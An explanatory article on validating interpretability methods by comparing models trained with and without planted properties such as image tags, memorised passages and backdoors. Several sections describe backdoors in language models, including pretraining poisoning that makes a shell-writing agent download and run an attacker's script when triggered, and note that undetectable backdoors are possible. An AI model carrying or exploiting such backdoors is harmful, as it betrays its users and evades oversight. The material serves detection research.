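# Testing interpretability claims with models trained on deliberately varied data

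## Why explanations of neural networks need models with known properties

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, the training data. Because engineers don't write the weights themselves, they know how a network was trained but not what it learned. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find this out. Its methods produce explanations, such as a picture of the pixels that mattered to a classification or a list of the concepts that a language model represents internally.

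For an ordinary network, there is no known correct answer against which to check an explanation. One remedy is to train two networks the same way, except that one network's training data contains a chosen property, and then test whether an interpretability method reveals the difference. The property might be a misleading visual cue, a false belief, or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

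### Convincing and wrong

A network's correct outputs do not show how it computes them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that two models with identical behaviour may run on very different computations, one using robust features of the input and the other a brittle shortcut. *XAI-Units*, by Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), reports that methods that score each input's contribution to an output often contradict one another about the same model. Researchers cannot simply side with the majority of methods, and the usual metrics for ranking them are mostly heuristics, because in most cases nobody knows each input's true contribution.

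How convincing an explanation looks is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. A saliency map is an image that marks the pixels to which a model's output is most sensitive. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and needs neither a model nor training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the filter's output. The filter draws a bird's outline whatever network is under study, so seeing that outline in a saliency map does not show that the network based its answer on the bird, though a viewer will naturally conclude that it did.

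### Two classifiers and a tag

A well-known case shows what an explanation can achieve and why one success proves little. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other was an older kind of model built on Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. A heatmap of the neural network's decision marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector model's heatmap marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small source tag that nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer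 from "car" to "horse".

So the heatmap was right, but nobody could calculate what share of the network's shortcuts heatmaps reveal, because nobody knew how many there were. People who inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes missed at least one: the network partly recognised aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the edges of the pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only when they clustered the heatmaps by computer.

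The obvious fix is to put the tag there on purpose. Researchers train one classifier on a set of photographs, then paste a small tag into the corner of every horse picture and train another classifier of the same design on the altered set. The tag is a planted property, which is something researchers put into a model through its training data so that they know it is there. The classifier trained on the tagged pictures is called the treated model, and the one it is compared with is called a reference model. There are several kinds of reference model, and the choice matters a good deal.

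One test gives both classifiers the same tagged picture of a horse. A correct explanation marks the tag for the treated model and only the horse for the reference model, whose training data never paired tags with horses. A method that marks the tag for both has identified something about the picture but nothing about the models, and a method that marks the horse for both has missed the planted property. A picture of an untagged horse makes a much weaker test because there is no tag to mark.

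All this assumes that the treated model uses the tag, which pasting tags into the training data does not guarantee. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, estimating bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image from the pre-puberty class. They then added the tag to untagged images that the model had assigned to other classes, and measured the share that moved into the pre-puberty class, which they called the spurious score. They classed a model as relying on the tag if its score was above 0.85, and as normal only if its score stayed below 0.1 for every class and every cue they tested.

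The answer key for the tag-reliant model was an explanation that marks only the tag. A high score shows that adding the tag is enough to change the answer, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the bones. An accurate explanation might mark both the tag and the bones.

### What the methods look at

Much of the recent work concerns language models. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. It can give a large model a chosen property with less compute than training from scratch. A random seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with different seeds end with different weights even when the data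 are the same.

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes from a particular input, so they change with every input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activations travel along a residual stream: a running list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez and colleagues write the update for one layer, leaving out some rescaling, as

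new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

where attention moves information between tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms it at each token separately. Because the layers only add, researchers can ask what each one contributed.

Five kinds of explanation recur in tests with planted properties.

- A saliency map, in its simplest form, is the gradient of the model's score for a class with respect to each pixel: how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly.
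- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. Success shows that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that the model uses it. A probe might well find the tag in both horse classifiers, since the tag is there in the picture for either of them to encode.
- The logit lens takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the model's own last step to it, the one that turns the stream into next-token probabilities. The result is a guess at what the model would output if it stopped there.
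- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, with some strength, and looks at how the output changes. It is an intervention, so it can show that a direction affects behaviour, which a probe alone cannot.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. The hope is that each direction, or feature, matches one concept. People or language models then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

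### Scrambling the weights

The easiest way to get a model with a known property is to give a network random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it learned must be false. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues used this to test saliency maps. They took a trained image classifier, replaced its weights with random ones layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced practically the same map however many layers were randomized.

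Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave an intermediate result. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had lost their trained weights, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once, which anyone judging by eye would have missed.

The same paper contains a shuffled-label test, which is closer to the example of the tagged horses. Adebayo and colleagues trained one network on correctly labelled images and another on the same images with the labels shuffled, until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The two networks differ only because their training data differ. But shuffling destroys every relation between image and label at once, so a change in a method's map shows that the method responds to something the network learned, but not what that something is.

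*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) accepts the principle behind these verdicts but disputes the tasks used to reach them. When a picture contains a single object on an empty background, a correct map looks much like a tracing of the object, so the comparison can mislead. The paper's alternative tasks put two objects in each picture, such as a shape and a digit, with one model trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these tasks. Its maps marked the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the pictures used to test it.

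Researchers have since run the randomisation check on most other kinds of explanation, with troubling results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper's own experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights. A simple probe on the activations still classified the sentences as positive or negative with better than chance accuracy.

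In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of those models. They then had another language model label the features and scored how well the labels fitted. In many settings, and especially for the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. The autoencoders did pick up some effect of training that this standard score did not reflect. In trained models, the features of later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random copies they stayed tied to one token or a few.

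The check takes little compute, since 20 random copies are enough for a p-value just under 0.05, according to the calculation in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A method that gives the same answer for a trained and a random network cannot show what training did. Passing the check shows much less than failing it, and the same paper calls the removal of such artefacts "a low bar". Because a random network recognises neither horses nor tags, a method could distinguish it from the treated classifier every time and still mark the horse where it should mark the tag.

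### Writing the answer into the weights

At the other extreme, researchers can build a network whose whole computation they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer. One of these programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled model, an MLP layer writes a 1 wherever the token is an x, and the next attention layer averages those values. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream. The model doesn't compute the fraction until that attention layer, so a probe that seemed to find it earlier would be detecting something else.

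A compiled model comes with a complete description of how it computes its output, but it is an unusual network. Most of its weights are zero, and nobody will write a chatbot this way. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on such models as a minimum requirement. They also tried to make the models more natural by training them to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. After a little of this ordinary training, a sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but the original program no longer described its computation accurately. Its layers produced different numbers from the original's, and it seemed to store each token's target position as a single quantity, where the program used a separate slot for every position.

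*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained to follow a known circuit, meaning a known set of components and connections. The training procedure runs the network on one input, replaces one component's activations with those from a different input, and penalises the network unless its output changes exactly as the circuit's would under the same swap. It also swaps the activations of components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. Without this second penalty, components outside the circuit still influenced the output.

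The resulting weights look much like those of normally trained networks. On the benchmark's 16 main models, ACDC, which finds circuits by intervening on connections, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier tests had found the two about equal, but those tests relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand and could not be sure were correct. Gupta and colleagues note that their training left the models with unusually small gradients, which may be why some gradient-based methods did badly. Part of the result could therefore come from how the models were trained. The models are also tiny, with one task each and too few features for a fair test of sparse autoencoders.

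Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided that last problem by not using a network. They generated artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a fixed set of 3,200, with some directions far more common than others. Then they trained four leading designs of sparse autoencoder to recover the directions. All four reconstructed the activations well, explaining about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all from among the most common, and the fourth found 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The experiment cannot show whether real language models store concepts in the way this artificial data assumes.

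### Planting the answer through the data

Planting a property through training data makes the test more realistic but leaves most of the model's workings unknown. The model can be of any size and any ordinary design, it learns in the ordinary way, and the property can be of a kind that people worry about. In the horse example, researchers know that the treated classifier uses the tag, but not which layer detects it or how the activations encode it. They can therefore check an explanation's claim that the tag matters, but not its claim that the tag matters because of a particular direction in layer 12.

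Lee and colleagues raise a more basic objection. An answer key that researchers derive from the data describes what a model should learn, but an imperfect trained model may have learned something else. Their benchmark therefore relies mainly on handcrafted networks, each of which isolates one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software. The objection is a sound reason to measure the treated model's behaviour before grading any explanation of it, and the spurious score provides that measurement.

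*Pando* (2026) tests interpretability tools on language models trained to follow a known decision rule, which takes the form of a tree of yes-or-no questions. Some of the models learn to explain their answers faithfully, some to give false explanations, and some to give none. The explanations are varied because a model will often disclose its hidden rule when asked, and success is then little evidence that tools for examining the model's internals work. *Pando* also limits how many questions an investigator may ask the model. It scores each tool on behaviour, by how much the tool improves predictions of the model's answers to new inputs compared with questioning alone.

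Even when tests confirm that the treated classifier uses the tag and the reference model does not, the two models may also differ in random seed or training time. A method that tells them apart may then be detecting one of those differences instead of the use of the tag.

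## How a pair of models is built and what its difference can show

Researchers cannot remove every unwanted difference between two models, but their choice of reference model decides which ones remain.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a language model on 10,000 question-answer pairs. In 500 of these, the question contains the made-up word "velotrix" and the answer brings up beekeeping. The treated model learns a backdoor, so it brings up beekeeping when the word appears and answers normally otherwise. The researchers then apply an interpretability method and need something to compare the method's output with.

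### Three references for a fine-tuned model

The easiest reference model to obtain is the ancestor, the earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from which the treated model was trained. It already exists, and outside auditors also have it when the original model is public. But the ancestor lacks all of the fine-tuning, and the backdoor is only a small part of that. The treated model also learned the length and tone of the answers, the subjects of the 10,000 questions, and the word "velotrix" itself. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that a comparison with the ancestor cannot distinguish a method that detects the backdoor from one that detects the fine-tuning in general.

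A sibling starts from the same checkpoint and gets a similar amount of ordinary training without the planted property, for instance on 10,000 other questions with normal answers. This controls for the changes that any fine-tuning would cause. But "velotrix" never appears in the sibling's training data, and the questions in that data may cover other subjects. If a method reports "velotrix" for the treated model and nothing for the sibling, it may have detected only that the word occurs in the treated model's training data.

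A matched control is trained on the same prompts as the treated model and with the same training recipe, including the objective, learning rate, data mixture, number of steps and choice of which weights to update. Only the planted property differs. In the example, the control learns from the same 10,000 questions, including the 500 with "velotrix", but every answer is normal. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such a control for each of their backdoors, and some apparent detections also appeared in the controls.

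The choice of matched control depends on what the researchers count as the property. The treated model trained on 500 answers about bees and the control on none, so a method that returns "bees" might reflect the subject of those answers, whether or not the model links bees to "velotrix". To test for the link, the researchers could use a stricter control, with the 500 bee answers scattered at random over the questions. Both training sets would then contain the word and the subject equally often, but only the treated model's would reliably pair them. The stricter control would also behave unusually, because it would tend to mention bees in about one answer in 20.

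### Two branches from one checkpoint

The same idea works in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) used it in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* to study how models come to reproduce long passages of their training data word for word. They took a checkpoint of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, and trained it further in two runs. The control run continued with the original data in the original order. The treated run used the same data, except that chosen passages replaced a little of the text at regular intervals.

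The passages had to be new to the model, so Huang and colleagues took 100 passages of 256 tokens each from web documents published after the cutoff date of Pythia's data, and checked that none shared more than 50 consecutive characters with that data. In their main experiments, the insertions made up less than 0.04% of the training text.

Both runs also began with the same optimiser state. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, uses running averages of past gradients to set the size of each update. If these averages start empty, the first few batches of text have too large an effect. For most of the experiments, the team therefore trained on a million examples first, so that the averages resembled those of a model in the middle of pretraining.

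Replacing text instead of adding it also keeps the rest of the data in the same order in both runs. An added passage would push every later example back by one place, so the runs would differ in the order of their data as well as its content. The drawback is that the treated model never sees the text that the passages replaced.

To fit each run on a single graphics processor (GPU), Huang and colleagues cut the training sequences from the 2,048 tokens used in real pretraining to 256 and used much smaller batches. Both models got the same changes, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the results strictly apply only to the modified recipe.

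One experiment used about 2,000 tokens from passages that the treated model had reproduced verbatim. The control model, which had never trained on those passages, predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly. Without the control model, that quarter would have been counted as memorized, even though ordinary knowledge of language was enough to produce it.

The largest Pythia model studied seemed to have memorised some passages that occurred only once or twice in its training data. In many of these cases, a checkpoint from before the passage occurred could already produce it or something close to it. Comparing a model with such an ancestor can therefore rule out exposure as the cause of a behaviour, but it is a poor basis for concluding that exposure was the cause.

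### Pretraining twice from scratch

The design that takes the most compute repeats the whole of pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained standard language models on a large English web corpus and perturbed models on the same corpus with extra texts inserted, including book passages, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions. The core suite has eight models, one for each combination of data version, size (1 or 8 billion weights) and length of training (100 or 500 billion tokens).

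Wei and colleagues inserted each text into the corpus 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random. The texts with zero copies come from the same sources as the others, so they show how well a perturbed model handles texts of this kind that it wasn't trained on. This only works if the corpus doesn't already contain those texts, so they searched it for existing matches and deleted 7,540 documents. When a text was very short and removing its matches would have meant deleting too many documents, they dropped the text from the experiment instead.

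The insertions changed 0.08% of the tokens in the shorter runs and 0.016% in the longer ones, and the perturbed models did as well as the standard models on general tests. Because a single run included so many planted texts, one kind might have affected how well the model learned another. To check this, the team trained three more 1-billion-weight models, one with only the copyright-related texts, one with only the private information and one with only the test questions. Each behaved like the fully perturbed model on the kind of text planted in its data.

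Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the design to a backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, with and without a small share of poisoned documents. They then trained all the models to write shell commands for a user. The poisoned documents linked a trigger, such as a certain kind of file path, to a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The clean models never produced that command, even when the prompt contained the trigger.

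Repeated pretraining is the most realistic of these designs, because the model is exposed to the property while it learns everything else. But two runs from scratch have far longer to diverge than two short branches, so the resulting models are less closely matched. Repeated pretraining also takes more compute. Training one 8-billion-weight Hubble model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 GPU-hours. Ten such pairs would take about 152,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 200,000 for the entire Hubble suite. Huang and colleagues needed about 16 hours on one GPU to train a branch of their 2.8-billion-weight model.

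| Reference model | What the pair shares | What differs besides the planted property |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | Weights before fine-tuning | Every other effect of fine-tuning: extra steps, answer style, subject matter, mere familiarity with the trigger |
| Sibling | Starting weights and roughly the amount of training | Prompts and subject matter; usually the seed |
| Matched control | Starting weights, recipe and prompts | Incidental features of the changed answers, such as length or topic; the seed, unless researchers fix it |
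| Second branch from one checkpoint | Starting weights, optimiser state, recipe, and nearly all data in the same order | The ordinary text that the insertions replaced |
| Second pretraining run | Recipe and nearly all data | The replaced text; the seed, unless researchers fix it; whatever drift builds up over the whole of training |

### The effect of exposure

A short formula states what all these designs try to measure. Let D1 be the dataset with the planted property and D0 the dataset without it. The training procedure A takes a dataset and a seed s and returns a trained model, A(D, s). Let m be a measurement on that model, such as 1 if an interpretability method flags a backdoor and 0 if it does not. Then

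effect of exposure = average over seeds s of [ m(A(D1, s)) − m(A(D0, s)) ]

The same quantity appears in research on how training data shape models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and they call the difference between the two averages the mean influence of the data. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses the language of causal inference, in which each run has two potential outcomes, one with the data and one without. Only one can be observed, because a run either includes the data or doesn't. The reference model substitutes for the missing outcome, and the right-hand column of the table lists ways the substitute falls short.

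Some methods need two models as input. Model diffing, which studies how two related models differ, usually compares a fine-tuned model with its ancestor. Applying the formula then takes two comparisons, one between the treated model and the ancestor and one between the matched control and the ancestor. The ancestor is part of the measurement method here, and subtracting the control's result from the treated model's gives the effect of exposure.

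An average can also hide an effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Planted data might likewise make a method's scores vary more without changing their mean, so researchers should look at the individual scores as well.

### Why more prompts do not replace more models

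A team that varies the dataset and trains one treated model and one control has only one observation per dataset, even if it tests the models on thousands of prompts. Each model answers every prompt with the same weights, so an accident of its training run affects all its answers. Testing more prompts gives a more precise description of these two models, but no information about what a second run on the same data would produce.

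In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an artifact, which is a single trained model, and the procedure that produces it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, a widely used early language model, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. A test of one copy supports conclusions about that copy, but claims about the effect of training data concern the procedure and need several copies.

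Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the rate at which a model shows some behaviour varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the result on a single prompt varies with a standard deviation of 50 points. For n models with k different prompts each, the standard error of the average rate is

√(10²/n + 50²/(n × k))

One model with 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 10.1 points. Ten models with 100 prompts each, the same total, give a standard error of 3.5 points. Using a million prompts with the single model would only reduce its error to 10.0 points.

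The assumption of ten points may be too low. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, one backdoor's success rate ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the seed, with about 1,000 prompts per model. Results in neighbouring fields also vary by seed. *f-INE* (2025) reports inconsistent scores across seeds for methods that estimate the influence of training examples, and *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports the same for methods meant to make a model forget.

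Sellam and colleagues propose a way to account for both sources of uncertainty. Their procedure randomly samples the seeds and, separately, the test items, both with replacement, then recomputes the difference between treated and reference models. The spread of the results over many repetitions indicates how uncertain the original estimate is. If each treated model shares a starting checkpoint with one reference model, the two are sampled as a pair. This often reduces the uncertainty, because effects common to both models cancel out when one result is subtracted from the other.

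In general, the unit of replication is whatever the researchers assigned to a condition. For a backdoor or a false belief, that is the whole model. In *Hubble*, the researchers randomly assigned individual texts, so a single perturbed model provides thousands of separate observations on whether that model remembers repeated texts better than unrepeated ones. Testing whether a new run would give the same answer requires replicating the whole model, and the core suite has only one run for each combination.

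One reference run is occasionally enough. Hu and colleagues trained each of their clean models only once, which would be a weakness if they were measuring something like a benchmark score. But a clean model has practically no chance of producing a command that contains the attacker's web address, so a second clean run would correct little. Interpretability methods seldom produce such distinctive output.

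### Five conclusions of rising strength

A difference between treated and reference models can support several conclusions:

1. Exposure to the planted property changed the model.
2. The method's output responds to exposure.
3. The method's output identifies the property.
4. The method's output identifies the mechanism that produces the behaviour.
5. The method would do as well on properties that nobody planted.

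Researchers can show that exposure changed the model with behavioural tests alone. Comparing weights does not help, because changing even a single training example changes them. In the beekeeping example, researchers would measure how often "velotrix" leads to an answer about bees in the treated models and in the matched controls. The difference between these rates should be larger than the differences between models trained on the same data with different seeds.

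To show that an interpretability method's output responds to exposure, researchers need a null distribution, the range of scores the method gives when the planted property is absent. They get it by running the method on several matched controls, and the treated models' scores should mostly fall outside it. A sibling gives a rougher idea of this range, and the ancestor alone gives none. Adebayo and colleagues' shuffled-label test can support this kind of conclusion but no stronger one.

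If a method identifies the planted property, someone who doesn't know what the researchers planted should be able to work it out from the method's output. A different score for the two models is not enough. One test uses ten models, each with a different planted property. A judge sees the ten outputs in random order and picks a property for each from a list. Guessing gives one correct answer on average, and a judge who guesses independently each time would get four or more right only about 1% of the time. Having the judge describe each property without a list would be harder and closer to a real audit. Either way, the researchers should fix the scoring rules in advance, because a long list of words will usually contain something that a hopeful reader can connect to the planted property. They should also mix in outputs from the matched controls to measure how often the judge reports the property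 in models that don't have it.

Testing a claim about mechanism requires an intervention. If a method attributes the bee answers to a certain direction in the activations, removing that direction should stop those answers without changing others, and adding it to the reference model should make that model mention bees. Huang and colleagues ran the second kind of test on their branched models. They gave both models the opening of a memorised passage, copied internal activations from the treated model into the control, and recorded whether the control then produced the memorised text. Copying activations at the last layer made the control produce the next memorised token in 85% of cases, which mainly showed that the two models were similar enough for the swap to make sense. Copying activations at any single place almost never made the control produce four or more memorised tokens in a row.

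They then tested how much the recitation depended on the treated model's new weights. For each layer, they compared copying the output of the treated model's MLP into the control with copying only its input, so that the control's own MLP had to compute the output. In most layers, copying only the input achieved more than half the effect of copying the output, and the attention layers gave a similar result. The control had never trained on the passages, so much of the mechanism for reciting them was already there from general language learning. A few early layers differed more between the two models, and there the control's own components achieved only about 30% of the effect. A method that looks only at what differs between two models can therefore find what training added and still miss most of the mechanism, because the mechanism also uses parts that both models have.

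The claim about unplanted properties matters most in practice, but pairs alone cannot establish it because every property in them is planted. It becomes more plausible if a method succeeds on many kinds of property, planted in several ways and at a range of strengths. It also becomes more plausible if the method finds properties in ordinary models that researchers confirm by other means, such as the source tag in the horse pictures. This evidence can support the claim for properties that resemble the tested ones, but not for every property, because, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note, it is possible in principle to build backdoors that no detector can find.

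### When a method finds nothing

When a method finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret even if researchers know exactly what they put into the training data, because the model may not have retained it. Wei and colleagues trained one 1-billion-weight model in which the extra texts appeared only during the first quarter of training, and the finished model had not memorised them. A method that finds nothing about those texts is correct. Researchers therefore have to test the model's behaviour before they test the method.

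The measurement may also be too insensitive to detect a real difference. An 8-billion-weight Hubble model gave measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages with four copies in its training data than to passages with none. A stricter test, based on exact reproduction, showed no difference until the passages had 16 copies.

The form of the question also affects what a test reveals. In the inserted chat logs, each username's remarks reflected an assigned personality. When Wei and colleagues gave the model a username and ten personality descriptions, it chose little better than at random. When they gave it a description and ten usernames, it chose correctly up to 34% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The model had learned the information, but only the second question revealed it, so Wei and colleagues treat all their measurements as lower bounds on what the models had memorised.

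Small samples add to the problem. If a method misses the property in all ten treated models, its true detection rate could still be as high as 26%, because a method with that rate would miss ten times in a row about 5% of the time. For unplanted properties in ordinary models, the method's detection rate is usually unknown, so we can't say how surprising a miss would be.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers train ten models with the "velotrix" backdoor and ten matched controls, each with a different seed, and confirm that the backdoor works in all of the first ten and in none of the others. They apply a method that either flags a model as backdoored or does not. These numbers are invented:

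| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Matched controls | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The method's sensitivity, the share of treated models it flags, is 9/10 = 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of controls it flags, is 6/10 = 60%. The difference, 30 percentage points, is the estimated effect of exposure on the method's output.

Without the controls, the researchers would have reported a detection rate of 90%. The controls suggest that about six of the nine flags would have appeared without the backdoor, perhaps because the method reacts to an unfamiliar word in the training data. Running the method on the ancestor would not have revealed this. If the method compares a model with its ancestor, it would have compared two identical models and found nothing to flag.

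Even the 30 points are uncertain. The usual approximation for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives

√(0.9 × 0.1/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10) ≈ 0.18

and a 95% interval from about −6 to 66 points. The approximation is crude for samples this small. Newcombe's interval, which copes better with them, runs from about −8 to 60 points. Fisher's exact test, which asks how often a gap at least this large would arise if the backdoor made no difference, gives a probability of 0.30. So the data are compatible with a method that responds strongly to the backdoor and also with one that does not respond at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 32 models of each kind.

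Treating each prompt as an independent observation can make the uncertainty look too small. Suppose the method gives a separate verdict for each of 100 prompts per model, and the rates are again 90% and 60%. With 1,000 verdicts on each side, the same formula gives an interval from 26 to 34 points. But if the verdicts depend mostly on the model and hardly on the prompt, the experiment still has only about 20 independent observations, and this interval is far too narrow.

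Pairing can help somewhat. Suppose each treated model shares a seed with one control, and the method flags both models in six pairs, only the treated model in three, and neither in one. The totals are as before, but only the three pairs with different verdicts provide information about the backdoor's effect. If the backdoor made no difference, all three would differ in the same direction a quarter of the time, so ten pairs are still too few.

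Suppose that the two rates are accurate, and that half of the models an auditor examines contain a backdoor like this one while the rest resemble the matched controls. When the method flags a model, the probability of a backdoor rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. When it does not, the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. For this kind of backdoor, she would therefore learn more from the absence of a flag than from a flag. She can calculate this only because someone measured how often the method misses such backdoors.

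## Planted cues as tests of saliency maps and probes

The first large tests of explanations against planted cues, from 2020 to 2022, used image classifiers and small networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers, all long out of date. Two problems from those tests persist in tests on newer language models. A method may help people find a cue only if they already suspect it, and it may detect information that a model contains but does not use.

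### Birds in the sky

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird placed against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. To confirm that the network had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, and it classified 97% correctly.

They then ran 15 saliency methods and compared the maps with an answer key that puts all the weight on the background and none on the animal. They scored each map by its structural similarity (SSIM) to the key, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. On a more lenient key, which multiplies the first by the method's own map of the bare background, all 15 scored at least 0.78. But a high score on the lenient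 key mainly shows that adding an animal left the rest of the map unchanged, so the first key is the better test.

This experiment had no reference model, so a method that marks the background of every picture regardless of what the network has learned would also have done well.

The same paper does compare a pair of models for a different defect, mislabeled training images. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with the labels of 10% of its training images flipped, then compared its maps for those images with the maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign that the labels had changed. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the first network's training accuracy was 93.2%, so it may not have learned many of the flipped labels. Where it had not learned one, an unchanged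 map is correct.

They also asked 54 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. When participants saw gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant model highlighted something unexpected, yet some recommended it anyway. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

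### When nobody has named the cue

The 2022 study that pasted hospital tags onto hand X-rays compared a model that relied on the tag with one that, judging by its spurious score, did not. Adebayo and colleagues repeated the test on knee X-rays and dog breeds, and with two more cues, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

They gave both models pictures with the tag and measured how closely each map matched a key that marks only the tag. Each cell below gives the similarity for the treated model, then for the normal one. SmoothGrad is the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the picture.

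| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The treated models' maps scored well against the key, especially with Guided Backpropagation, but the normal models' maps matched it almost as well, even though those models did not use the tag. The largest difference in the table is 0.21. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map matched the key slightly better for the model that ignored the tag. A tag tends to show up in the map whether or not the model uses it, so a single map with a bright tag is much weaker evidence of use than it seems.

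An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may also have no images that contain it. On clean bone-age images, the maps of the two models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The lower figures mean that the maps differed quite a lot, but they could not highlight a tag that was absent from the images. The difference may not even come from the planted cue. To check, one would need to measure the similarity between the maps of two normal models trained with different seeds.

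A model's dependence on the blurred background was even harder to detect. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew about the blur and tested for it.

Other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, such as a bone feature or a tag. It distinguished treated models from normal ones when the researchers included the tag or the stripes among the concepts, but with only medical concepts, the two models' concept rankings did not differ significantly. Another method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a treated model, more of the top-ranked images contained the cue, but only if the image being explained also contained it.

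So these methods can help confirm a suspicion. The user has to choose a picture that contains the cue, ask about the class that goes with it, and for TCAV also name the cue. The source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in horse photographs was easy to find because it was so common that anyone who looked at enough horse heatmaps would have seen it.

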